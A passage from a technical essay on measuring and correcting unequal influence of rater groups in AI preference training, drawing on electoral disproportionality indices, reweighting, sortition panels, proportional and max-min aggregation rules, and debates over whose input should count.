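| Older, rural | 25% | 50% |

Half of the raters are younger and half live in cities, as in the population. The Loosemore–Hanby index is 0 for age alone or place alone. For the four combinations of age and place it is 50 points, because half of the influence would have to move between groups to match the population. The hidden imbalance can be larger with more attributes. If a population divides evenly on three independent yes-or-no attributes, a pool of raters can match it on each attribute and still have an index of 75 points for the combinations. With seven attributes, the index can exceed 98 points.

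The nested formula can separate the visible part of such an imbalance from the hidden part. Suppose the two large combinations each had 45% of the raters and the other two each had 5%. The divergence would be 0.511, with age contributing 0 and place within each age group contributing 0.511. Starting with place instead of age would give the same total.

A similar identity holds for elections. Wada and Kamahara (2024), in a summary of *A unified approach to measuring unequal representation*, describe two ways to split unequal representation into parts that add up to the same total. The first adds the disproportionality between parties to the inequality among each party's voters in different districts. The second adds malapportionment to the effect of wasted votes within districts.

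Extreme cases like the four-cell pool are unlikely to arise by accident, but milder ones are common in machine learning. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews experiments in which standard methods for making classifiers fair often met their constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them on combinations of attributes.

### Whether the combinations matter

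An unbalanced combination affects the trained model only if people with that combination have preferences that their separate attributes do not predict. Suppose 40% of older rural people prefer a certain answer, living in a city adds 10 percentage points, and being younger adds 20. Then 50% of older urban people, 60% of younger rural people and 70% of younger urban people prefer it. The population and the four-cell pool both average 55%, although the pool is missing half of the combinations.

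If 90% of younger rural people preferred the answer instead of 60%, the population average would be 62.5%. The pool has no younger rural raters, so its average would still be 55% and its comparisons would contain no sign of the error.

Few datasets can be used to test which case is more realistic. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety-rating datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and their geographical background. Only 8 of 1,062 candidates qualified. The researchers assigned the raters to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar values according to the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings after accounting for demographics.

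They then tested whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity differed between zones. They found clear evidence of this in only one dataset, D3, which contains about 153,000 ratings of potentially offensive text. But D3 was also the largest dataset and the only one with a balance of ages and genders within each zone. The other seven may not have had enough people in the right combinations to detect an effect, so their negative results are weak evidence that combinations don't matter.

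### Hanretty's index for voter types

In countries where people cast two votes, many support two parties and so also belong to more than one group. Hanretty extends the Sainte-Laguë index to this case by calculating advantage ratios for types of voter instead of parties. A type consists of everyone who voted for the same party or pair of parties, regardless of which vote went to which party.

The calculation has four steps, which Hanretty applies to the 2021 Scottish Parliament election:

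1. Divide each party's seat share by the proportion of people who gave it at least one of their votes. The Scottish National Party (SNP) won 49.6% of the seats and had the support of 49.9% of voters, so its ratio is 0.994. The ratio for the Greens is 0.705.
2. Average the ratios of the parties that each type supported. People who voted for both the SNP and the Greens, almost 7% of voters, have a ratio of 0.85.
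3. Divide by the average ratio across all voters, which is 0.827. The average is below 1 because people who split their votes count towards two parties. The adjusted ratios are 1.20 for people who gave both votes to the SNP and 1.03 for those who split them between the SNP and the Greens.
4. Calculate the Sainte-Laguë index from the adjusted ratios, weighting each type by its share of the voters.

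The extended index is 5.3%, compared with 6.9% for the ordinary index, which overstates the SNP's advantage because it counts only party-list votes and ignores the party's constituency votes. Across elections with similar systems, the extended index is generally about two-thirds of the ordinary one. South Korea in 2012 and New Zealand in 2023 have almost the same ordinary index, but the extended index is much higher for South Korea, where voters who chose a smaller party often wasted that vote.

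The method could be adapted for raters by treating each combination of attributes as a type and averaging the advantage ratios of its attributes. For example, a younger rural person's ratio would be the average of the ratios for younger people and for rural people. But in the four-cell pool, every attribute has a ratio of 1, so every average is also 1. The index is therefore 0, even though half the population has no raters of its own type.

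The alternative is to give each combination its own advantage ratio. Two of the four combinations then have a ratio of 2 and the other two have a ratio of 0, so the ordinary Sainte-Laguë index is 1.

An index of 0 is reasonable if preferences simply add up across attributes, because younger urban raters can then represent younger rural people on matters of age, and older rural raters can represent them on rural matters. But if younger rural people have preferences specific to that combination, nobody in the pool can represent those preferences. A developer rarely knows in advance which is true, so the index for the combinations is safer to report.

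Both versions require the joint distribution, which is how many people have each combination. Election results don't show how many people voted for each pair of parties, so Hanretty estimated this from a survey and adjusted the survey weights to match each party's official totals. This was impossible for Albania's 2005 election because the survey included no voters for some parties that won seats.

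### Sparse combinations

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of attributes. Sana and colleagues balanced their panel of 145 raters on seven attributes. Even with only two categories per attribute, there would be 128 combinations.

If the 128 combinations were equally common in the population, a fair random draw of 145 people would include nobody from about 41 of them. The Loosemore–Hanby index would average about 36 points and the Sainte-Laguë index about 0.88, almost as high as in the four-cell pool. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite. An index computed over all 128 combinations would therefore mostly measure chance.

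Larger pools also have few annotators in many overlapping groups. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) counts annotators by combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and continent. In its table, 17 of 22 combinations for women had four or fewer English-language annotators, even after the researchers had removed rare combinations.

One compromise is to check pairs of attributes. Seven two-category attributes form 21 pairs with four combinations each, and in a pool of 145, each pair's Sainte-Laguë index would average only about 0.02 by chance. Checking pairs would detect the four-cell pattern, but not every imbalance. With three attributes, for example, a pool can match the population on every pair while leaving half of the eight three-way combinations empty.

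Kearns and colleagues search for the worst-treated subgroup automatically and weight each violation by the subgroup's size, so that very small subgroups don't dominate the result. They proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods can often do it well. For raters, the gap in percentage points already accounts for subgroup size, because it equals the subgroup's population share multiplied by its relative gap.

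Dropping small groups is riskier. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) excludes demographic categories with too few annotators to give a stable distribution of ratings. This is sensible for studying what each group thinks, but in an audit of influence it would leave out the groups that the developer had failed to recruit. If an auditor dropped C from the three-group example and rescaled the rest, the Loosemore–Hanby index would fall from 26.25 points to 22.5, and the ratio of the best-represented group to the worst would fall from 6 to 2.5.

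Saakyan and colleagues recommend multilevel models, which analyse all the ratings together and allow for differences between individual raters and items. These models can estimate the effects of age or culture without needing many raters in every combination of the two. But they estimate preferences rather than influence, so a combination with no raters still has an influence share of zero, however well a model predicts what its members would have chosen.

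### Missing information about raters

Most preference datasets record nothing about the raters' backgrounds, and even when developers ask, some raters decline to answer. Leaving out those who decline can hide much of the imbalance. Suppose 15 of the 30 raters in B do not state their group. Their 450 comparisons are 28% of the data. Of the remaining comparisons, A has 52.2%, B has 39.1% and C has 8.7%, and the Loosemore–Hanby index is 11.3 points instead of 26.25.

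An auditor can avoid this error by reporting a range. If the 450 comparisons could have come from any of the groups, the index could be anywhere from 0 to 26.25 points. The single figure of 11.3 looks precise but is wrong, while a range this wide shows that the records are too incomplete to settle the question.

The answers raters do give can also be misleading. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of longest residence or country of birth to current residence as a guide to culture, because a recent immigrant may not yet share the local values. They consider nationality less reliable than country of birth, partly because people with several nationalities may report whichever pays the most on a crowd-work platform.

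## Correcting the imbalance: reweighting, representative panels and proportional rules

A developer that knows which group each rater belongs to can correct much of the imbalance without collecting new data. The simplest method is to give more weight to comparisons from under-represented groups. The developer can also train only on a representative panel of raters, or change how training combines the judgments. These methods equalise different things, so a correction that looks complete by one measure of influence can leave another measure unchanged. The calculations for the three-group example are adaptations, not published results.

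### Weights and what they cost

The developer multiplies each comparison's term in the training average by p/q, where p is the group's share of the population and q is the group's share of the data. In the example, the weights are 1.33 for A, 0.53 for B and 3.2 for C. The groups' 600, 900 and 100 comparisons then count as 800, 480 and 320, or 50, 30 and 20% of the total. Input shares now match population shares, so the Loosemore–Hanby index falls from 26.25 points to 0.

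Reweighting adds noise because the result depends more heavily on a few judgments. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, gives the standard formula, which Leslie Kish proposed in 1965. Unequal weights multiply the variance of an estimate by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, CV² is 0.467, so the 1,600 weighted comparisons are only as informative as about 1,091 equally weighted ones (1,600 / 1.467).

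The effective number of raters, however, rises from about 75 to 90, because the weights reduce the influence of B's raters, who each had far more than the other raters. The number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons when people have firm, differing opinions, and less when most of the noise is in individual judgments.

C's ten raters now represent a fifth of the population, so each has 2% of the total influence, compared with 1% for each of B's and 0.83% for each of A's. If one of C's raters changed sides on a question, the split would move by two percentage points. A developer can limit this by capping the weights, but then some of the imbalance remains.

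| Weighting | Loosemore–Hanby | C's advantage ratio | Effective comparisons | Effective raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25 points | 0.31 | 1,600 | 75 |
| Equal total weight for each rater | 10 points | 0.50 | 1,250 | 100 |
| p/q, capped at 2 | 6.5 points | 0.68 | 1,272 | 98 |
| p/q | 0 points | 1.00 | 1,091 | 90 |

The cap looks like a good compromise here, since it removes three-quarters of the disproportion and leaves more effective raters and comparisons than full weighting does. But nearly all of the remaining disproportion falls on C.

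Kish's formula can overstate how much precision is lost through unequal weighting. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* notes that the formula applies to weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency, and that unequal weights can be efficient when some groups vary much more than others. If B's raters worked quickly and chose erratically, giving their comparisons less weight would lose little information.

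Weights that balance the whole dataset may not balance the comparisons that matter most. On the 400 comparisons about contested topics, the same weights bring the groups' shares to 38.5, 51.3 and 10.3%, which reduces the Loosemore–Hanby index from 45 to 21 points. Weights calculated for contested topics alone would remove the remaining imbalance, but each of group C's ten comparisons would need a weight of 8, and the effective number of comparisons would fall from 400 to about 141.

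### A test with simulated annotators

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of weighting on classifiers that detect offensive language. The method copies the annotations of under-represented groups until the proportions are right, which leaves the training formula unchanged. In the three-group example, a developer could use each of A's comparisons 5 times, each of B's twice and each of C's 12 times. Copying adds no information, so the loss of precision is the same as with weights.

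The researchers started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled, then simulated a population in which half the annotators were stricter than average and half more lenient. The gap from the average ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each type. An unbalanced dataset had only three from the strict type, and the corrected dataset included those three twice.

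Classifiers trained on unbalanced data were less accurate at estimating the probability that a person would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the gap between the two types. Correcting the proportions removed almost all of the extra error. The imbalance had barely affected the classifiers' yes-or-no classifications, so correcting it barely changed them. A developer who checked only how often a model picked the majority's answer could therefore miss both the problem and the improvement. The probabilities matter for reward models because they determine the rewards.

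For hate speech, which annotators reported much less often, the correction did not clearly help across all tweets, but it did help on those that divided the original annotators fairly evenly. The simulation also favoured weighting, because annotator type was the only cause of systematic differences. Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to people's judgments. Balancing a pool by age, for example, would not correct for a disagreement that follows religion.

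### Sortition panels

Citizens' assemblies face the same problem as rater pools, since some kinds of people volunteer more than others. Organisers often solve it by sortition, choosing members by lottery within demographic quotas. Sana and colleagues apply sortition to preference training in a method called Democratic Preference Optimization.

The quotas cover seven attributes of US adults, and many panels can satisfy them. An algorithm called LEXIMIN sets the probability of drawing each panel. It maximizes the lowest chance of selection for any rater, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with the same characteristics have the same chance. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members, drawn from the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons.

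The researchers used the lottery in two ways:

- The hard panel is a single draw. The model trains only on the comparisons of its 145 members, and each member has equal total weight.
- The soft panel keeps all 1,394 raters. Each rater's total weight is proportional to their chance of selection.

In the three-group example, C has only ten raters, so the largest exactly proportional panel has 50 members, with 25 from A, 15 from B and 10 from C. Each rater's chance of selection is 42% in A, 50% in B and 100% in C. A soft panel built from these chances gives every comparison the same relative weight as the ordinary weights p/q, so it also has about 90 effective raters. Both panels make input shares proportional and bring the Loosemore–Hanby index for the three groups to 0, but the hard panel discards half the raters and so has only 50.

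Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the two panels, they used the unweighted full pool and PRISM's census-matched US sample.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750, weighted |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 |

The evaluation used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained base model, five times per question and in random order.

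With the largest model, the hard panel's answer beat the full pool's 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2 to 63.4%), and the soft panel's beat the full pool's 52.0% of the time (50.6 to 53.4%). The hard panel's answer also beat the US sample's 57.6% of the time. At all three model sizes, the order from best to worst was the hard panel, the US sample, the soft panel, the full pool and the base model.

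### Was it representativeness?

Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing demographic representativeness makes models better reflect the values of a representative public, but their mathematics shows that this can't be the whole explanation. For any given model, the soft panel's training loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore give each group the same representation on average, yet one won 61.8% of its contests against the full pool and the other just over half.

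The soft panel used ten times as many comparisons, so its lower noise should have given it an advantage. But the hard panel was drawn only once, and its 145 members may happen to have had preferences close to the judge's. The experiment did not include a second panel from the same lottery or a random panel of 145 chosen without quotas. The confidence intervals don't account for this possibility, because they reflect variation between rankings and questions, not between panels or training runs.

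Repetition could also explain the hard panel's lead. All the models trained for 3,538 steps, which is two passes through the full pool's data but about 20 through the hard panel's, and the hard panel's model moved further from its starting point as a result. When the researchers shortened its training until it had moved about as far as the other models, it still came first, and its lead shrank only slightly. The distance moved therefore probably doesn't explain the lead, but repetition still might, because the shortened training still used each comparison about 12 times.

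The panel members' nationalities also suggest that matching the American public was not the main cause of the panel's success, since only 56 of the 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study. If it were the main cause, the census-matched US sample should have done at least as well by a standard that Americans wrote, but it did worse than the mostly foreign panel. However, the US sample was balanced on fewer attributes, and its raters did not have equal weight.

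The soft panel's narrow win over the full pool is better evidence for reweighting, because both models trained on the same comparisons. But the soft panel both weighted raters by their chance of selection and removed the extra influence of people who had made more comparisons, so either change could explain the win. A version that equalised activity without demographic weights would separate the two effects.

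### Proportional answers instead of proportional data

Even perfectly representative data can produce a model that almost always gives the majority's answer. Kim and colleagues therefore change the rule that turns comparisons into a model, so that an answer's probability roughly follows the share of people who like it best.

If the developer knew everyone's favourite answer, the model could give each answer with a probability equal to its share of favourites. This rule is known as random dictatorship because it is equivalent to following a randomly chosen person. But the developer can't work out those shares from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50-50. Every pair also splits 50-50 if all six possible rankings are equally common, yet Y is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite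 of a third of people in the second.

Comparisons do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is X chooses X in every comparison, so X's share of favourites can't exceed its lowest share of support against any other answer. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and set the probability of answer i to

uᵢ / (sum of all the u's)

The 23 raters in the earlier voting example, where pooled training favours Z, show how this works.

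| Answer | Share who like it best | Lowest support in any pair (u) | Probability under the new rule | Ratio to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 34.8% | 8 of 23 | 27.6% | 0.79 |
| Y | 39.1% | 11 of 23 | 37.9% | 0.97 |
| Z | 26.1% | 10 of 23 | 34.5% | 1.32 |

The rule guarantees that no ratio is below 1 divided by the sum of the u's. In this example, that minimum is 23/29, or about 0.79, and X's supporters get exactly that. A developer can calculate the minimum from the comparisons alone. With only two answers, the u's add up to 1 and the result is perfectly proportional.

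The method equalises how often each group gets its favourite answer. This would improve an index that uses the answers' probabilities as influence shares, but not an index of input shares, because the data stay the same. In the table, the Loosemore–Hanby index is 8.4 points, compared with 73.9 if the model always answered Z, and the smallest advantage ratio rises from 0 to 0.79.

But these are the favourites of the people in the data, not of the population. In the two-answer example, the rule gives B's answer 56.25% of the time with the data as collected and 30% of the time after weighting by p/q. The rule therefore works best with weights.

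Kim and colleagues prove that the rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Monotonicity: an answer's probability can't fall because people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours it too.
- Population-proportional alignment: every group gets at least some minimum fraction of its proportional share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with population share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

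RLHF without a penalty meets the first two axioms but fails the others. For a group with 30% of the population, the limit on manipulation is a generous 65%, although the actual gain is often much smaller. The axiom covers dishonest rankings but does not protect against a group that makes more comparisons.

With M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, or one fifth when there are ten answers.

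Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If one answer would beat every other in a majority vote, a method that always chooses it never chooses the answers other groups prefer. The researchers add a sharpness setting that moves gradually from proportional answers towards the majority's choice. They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a random film in 77.8% of comparisons, but at least one group never got its favourite. The proportional rule's choices won only 59.9%, but every group got at least 49% of its proportional share.

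The results for language models are weaker. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated people's favourite colours. The worst-served group got 9% of its proportional share, up from practically nothing under DPO, but the win rate fell from 86% to 62%. On a broader set of prompts with preferences simulated by GPT-4.1, the worst-served group's figure rose from 38% to 50% when groups differed over style, but only from 13% to 14% when they differed over the level of expertise. Kim and colleagues present these experiments as early evidence and consider measuring proportionality in language models an open problem.

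### Taking turns across prompts

A model answers many prompts, so it can also be proportional by satisfying different groups on different prompts. In an example from Peters, 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If several raters judge each prompt and their majority vote sets the training label, none of the labels favours emojis.

Phragmén's rule, a voting method from 1894, avoids this by tracking how often each voter has been satisfied. In each round it favours options popular with voters who have rarely been satisfied so far. If 30% of voters agree on at least one option in every round, the rule guarantees that they will be satisfied in at least 30% of rounds. Applied to preference data, it should make about 40% of the labels favour emojis.

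A proportional rule protects any group with shared preferences, even if no analyst has listed it. The developer doesn't need demographic records, but does need several raters for each prompt and a record of which judgments came from the same rater. The rule doesn't correct for a group's underrepresentation among the raters. If group C has ten of the 100 raters, it is entitled to 10% of the decisions unless the developer gives its raters more weight.

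Peters warns that proportionality could be lost when the developer trains a model on the labels. A simple calculation shows how. If the reward model can't distinguish the prompts that emoji lovers won from the rest, it learns only that 60% of labels favor responses without emojis. With a neutral starting model and β = 0.1, the trained model would then use emojis 1.7% of the time instead of 40%. Proportionality survives training only if the emoji lovers' wins follow a pattern the reward model can learn, such as winning in casual chats but not in work emails.

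To measure the improvement, developers should divide each group's success rate across decisions by its share of the population. A correction that works would raise the smallest of these ratios. Developers should calculate the ratios from the finished model's answers as well as from the labels.

### The angular mean

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for a single scoring rule that is proportional over many decisions. They assume each person scores an item by multiplying each of its features by a personal weight and adding the results, and they try to combine everyone's weights into one list.

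Their standard is individual proportionality. If a type of person makes up a share α of the population, the collective ranking should agree with that type's own ranking on at least a share α of all pairs of items, on average over many batches. Dividing the agreement rate by α gives an advantage ratio that measures agreement instead of influence, and the standard requires this ratio to be at least 1 for every type. The Loosemore–Hanby index would not be suitable, because the types' agreement rates don't add up to 100%.

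The ordinary arithmetic mean can fail completely at proportionality. Suppose 60% of people give brevity a weight of 1, and 40% give it a weight of −1 because they prefer long answers. The mean is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because this is positive, the collective rule ranks the shorter answer higher in every pair, and the minority never gets the ranking it prefers.

The angular mean treats each type's list of weights as an arrow and uses only its direction. It is the direction that minimises the sum, over all types, of population share times the squared angle to that type's arrow. In the example, the two arrows point in opposite directions, and the angular mean is 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's. If differences between items are equally likely to point in any direction, the rankings given by two arrows agree on a fraction 1 − angle/180° of pairs. The majority therefore agrees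 with the collective ranking on 60% of pairs and the minority on 40%.

Baharav and colleagues prove that this always works under the same assumption about the items. The angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180° from the arrow of a type with population share α. They show that if it were farther away, another direction on the far side of that arrow would have a smaller sum of squared angles, which is impossible because the mean is the direction that minimizes that sum.

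The example also shows a weakness in counting agreements. Suppose the only other feature is formality, which nobody cares about. An arrow 72° from pure brevity has a weight of 0.31 on brevity and 0.95 on formality, so the collective rule ranks answers mostly by formality. The minority gets its 40% largely on pairs that hardly differ in length. Its welfare is still lower than under a coin toss, though the loss is only about 31% as large as under the arithmetic mean, and the majority still gains.

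The researchers tested the rules on preferences about food donations, kidney allocation and the Moral Machine's trolley problems. They first used the original data, then kept only the two features that produced the widest disagreement. The table shows the smallest ratio of agreement to population share, with each person treated as a separate type.

| Dataset | People | Original data, arithmetic mean | Original data, angular mean | Two features, arithmetic mean | Two features, angular mean |
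|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 19 | 11 | 11 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 134 | 135 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 111 | 111 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

In the original data people mostly agreed, so the angular and arithmetic means were almost identical. The angular mean made a clear difference only after the researchers increased the disagreement. In a third test, they selected samples with a few widely separated clusters of people. The angular mean's ratio grew with the number of people, while the arithmetic mean's stayed near 1 and often fell below it.

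Treating each person as a separate type makes the standard very easy to meet. One person among 404 is entitled to agree with only 0.25% of the collective ranking, so a ratio of 3.3 means the worst-served person agreed with about 0.8% of it. An auditor who wants to protect groups should merge people with similar preferences before calculating the ratio.

A fixed scoring rule can't always be proportional within every batch, but the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. Proportional Sequential Borda, a more flexible rule, does better. It picks one item at a time, then reduces the weight of the people whose preferences that item satisfied. Its smallest ratios on the two-feature data were 5.7, 76 and 30. None of these experiments trained a language model. The angular mean also requires a reliable list of weights for each person or group, and most raters make too few comparisons to provide one.

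### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min methods do not try to match influence to population. They look for the model that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the usual training objective with

maximise, over models, the smallest value among the groups of (group's average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model))

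The method needs a separate reward model for each group but no demographic labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as small as possible. The weights therefore depend on how low each group's reward is instead of its share of the population.

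As a result, a group's size has no direct effect. In the two-answer example, suppose each side gains equally from its preferred answer and the starting model is neutral. Max-min training then gives each answer half the time, whether B is 30% of the population or 3%. At 3%, B's answer would appear at almost 17 times B's population share, and a disproportionality index based on the model's answers would be very high. The method equalises welfare, or at least raises its minimum, so the natural measure is the version of the Atkinson index that compares the lowest score with the average.

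Finding the worst-off group is hard because preference comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so different groups' rewards have no common zero point. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) makes it possible to compare groups by assuming that every reward is a linear function of the same features. It also proves that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal model would give the most varied answers. This tends to be the group with the weakest preferences or the least consistent raters, which is not necessarily the group the model serves worst.

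Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of rater groups, each pair with conflicting preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted both groups' choices fairly well, with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%. The next table shows how often the trained model's answer beat the original model's by the smaller group's standards.

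| Pair of groups | Pooled training, 10:1 | Pooled training, 1:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for max-min training, because the researchers describe the data for their group reward models as evenly divided. Max-min training looks much better than pooled training on unbalanced data, but balanced data alone account for about half of that improvement for the first pair and more than 70% for the others. The test used only 50 prompts, so the remaining gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

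The method's main practical weakness is that when the worst-off group is also small, that group's reward model has little data to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the earlier experiments, on film reviews, and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before max-min training served the two groups roughly equally well.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of shared preference features from everyone's comparisons, then estimates how much each group values each feature. The error in a group's rewards then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, instead of depending on the size of the group's own part of it. The researchers compared the methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained model's answers.

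| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most where the minority was smallest. In mathematics, it did worse than ordinary max-min training when the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. The max-min scores there also vary irregularly, with a lower score at 5% than at 1%, so differences of a few hundredths may not be meaningful.

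The simulated groups overlapped by design. In the mathematics task, the majority valued short answers and the minority valued guiding questions, but both gave correctness a weight of 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues note that their method reduces to ordinary max-min training if groups have no preferences in common, in which case C's ten raters would again be the only evidence of what C wants.

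## Should influence match population share?

A disproportionality index of zero is worth aiming for only if each group ought to have influence in proportion to its size. That depends on why the developer asks raters for their judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and the role determines whether proportional influence matters and why.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. Designers who think a rater got a case wrong have no reason to defer to that rater.

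In the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, so ignoring them would be irrational. They may know a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive.

In the authority model, the raters' decisions bind the developer because of who the raters are, even if the designers still disagree. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority. A group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to be bound.

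| Role of raters | Typical question | Whom to recruit | Importance of proportional influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers would | None |
| Evidence about facts | Is this answer true? | People with relevant knowledge and varied experience | Low |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | High, for accuracy |
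| Authority | Should the model be allowed to say this? | A random, representative sample | High, for fairness |

Under the extension model, Coyne considers complaints about unrepresentative raters misplaced, since people who judge as the designers do will probably resemble them.

Coyne separates diversity from representation when the goal is to gather evidence about facts. People can often foresee harms to their own group that outsiders miss, so the pool needs members of many groups, but not in proportion to their numbers. On this view, an advantage ratio of 0 is a serious warning, while ratios of 0.5 and 2 may both be harmless.

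When preference data is used as evidence of a community's views, it works like an opinion poll. A skewed pool of raters gives a biased estimate, which the developer can correct with weights. Under the authority model, accuracy is not enough, because a pool of men would have no authority to decide for women even if it made the same choices as a mixed pool.

Coyne recommends choosing raters' role to suit the question. Companies may set their model's tone themselves, because they own the model and their reputation depends on it. Who won the 2020 US election has a factual answer, but deciding whether a model should give that answer or refuse calls for the authority role, in which raters represent the public, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A single index for a whole dataset therefore mixes comparisons where influence should match population share with others where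 it need not. A developer could instead report the index only for questions on which raters represent the public.

### Which population?

Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect, including small children and animals, who would need other people to represent them. Adults could be sampled, or they could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a governance problem that requires legitimate input from the affected populations.

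The same pool of raters can look much fairer when the target population is narrower. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Suppose a developer recruited 3,000 raters in each of these countries in the same way, and each rater made the same number of comparisons. The table uses rounded population figures, including 1.45 billion for India, 59 million for Italy and 8.2 billion for the world.

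| Target population | India's advantage ratio | Italy's advantage ratio | Loosemore–Hanby index by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries with an equal say | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 points |
| Combined population of the five | 0.29 | 7.2 | 48 points |
| World population | 1.1 | 28 | 74 points |

The raters are the same in every row, but India has less than a third of its proportional influence in the second row and slightly more than its proportional influence in the third. India's figure is higher in the third row because almost three-quarters of the world's people have no influence.

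The user population, which many companies would choose as the target, changes quickly. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 people who had rated models for PRISM in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of them who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1%, and the share who used one daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. A target limited to users in 2023 would have excluded almost a fifth of these people, nearly all of whom had become users by 2025.

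Models also affect people who don't use them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. About 21% asked it to keep people safe, and some of them were thinking of harm to others, for example if the model helped terrorists. Users are therefore a reasonable target population for questions of tone, but too narrow for safety rules.

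### Should experts count for more?

There is a strong case for giving experts more influence on factual questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained errors. In two cases the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. One person dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is very small and the models date from 2023, but the cases show how even a perfectly representative pool of participants could teach a model falsehoods.

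Having many raters can sometimes make up for a lack of expertise. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if people judge independently and each is right more than half the time. A majority vote of about 40 people who are each right 60% of the time is as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time. But people often share the same misconceptions, and if most of them are wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Preference datasets also usually have only one rater per comparison, so there is no vote to correct that person's mistake.

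Safety is a harder case because it involves values as well as facts. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people and a group of safety experts judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers fitted simple rules to each person's judgments and to the experts' judgments, then compared the rules.

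Some people called a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would help prevent this misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had marked these replies as safe, but the safety policy did not clearly cover them. Experts may know better how likely a reply is to cause harm, but they cannot determine from that knowledge how much risk the public should accept.

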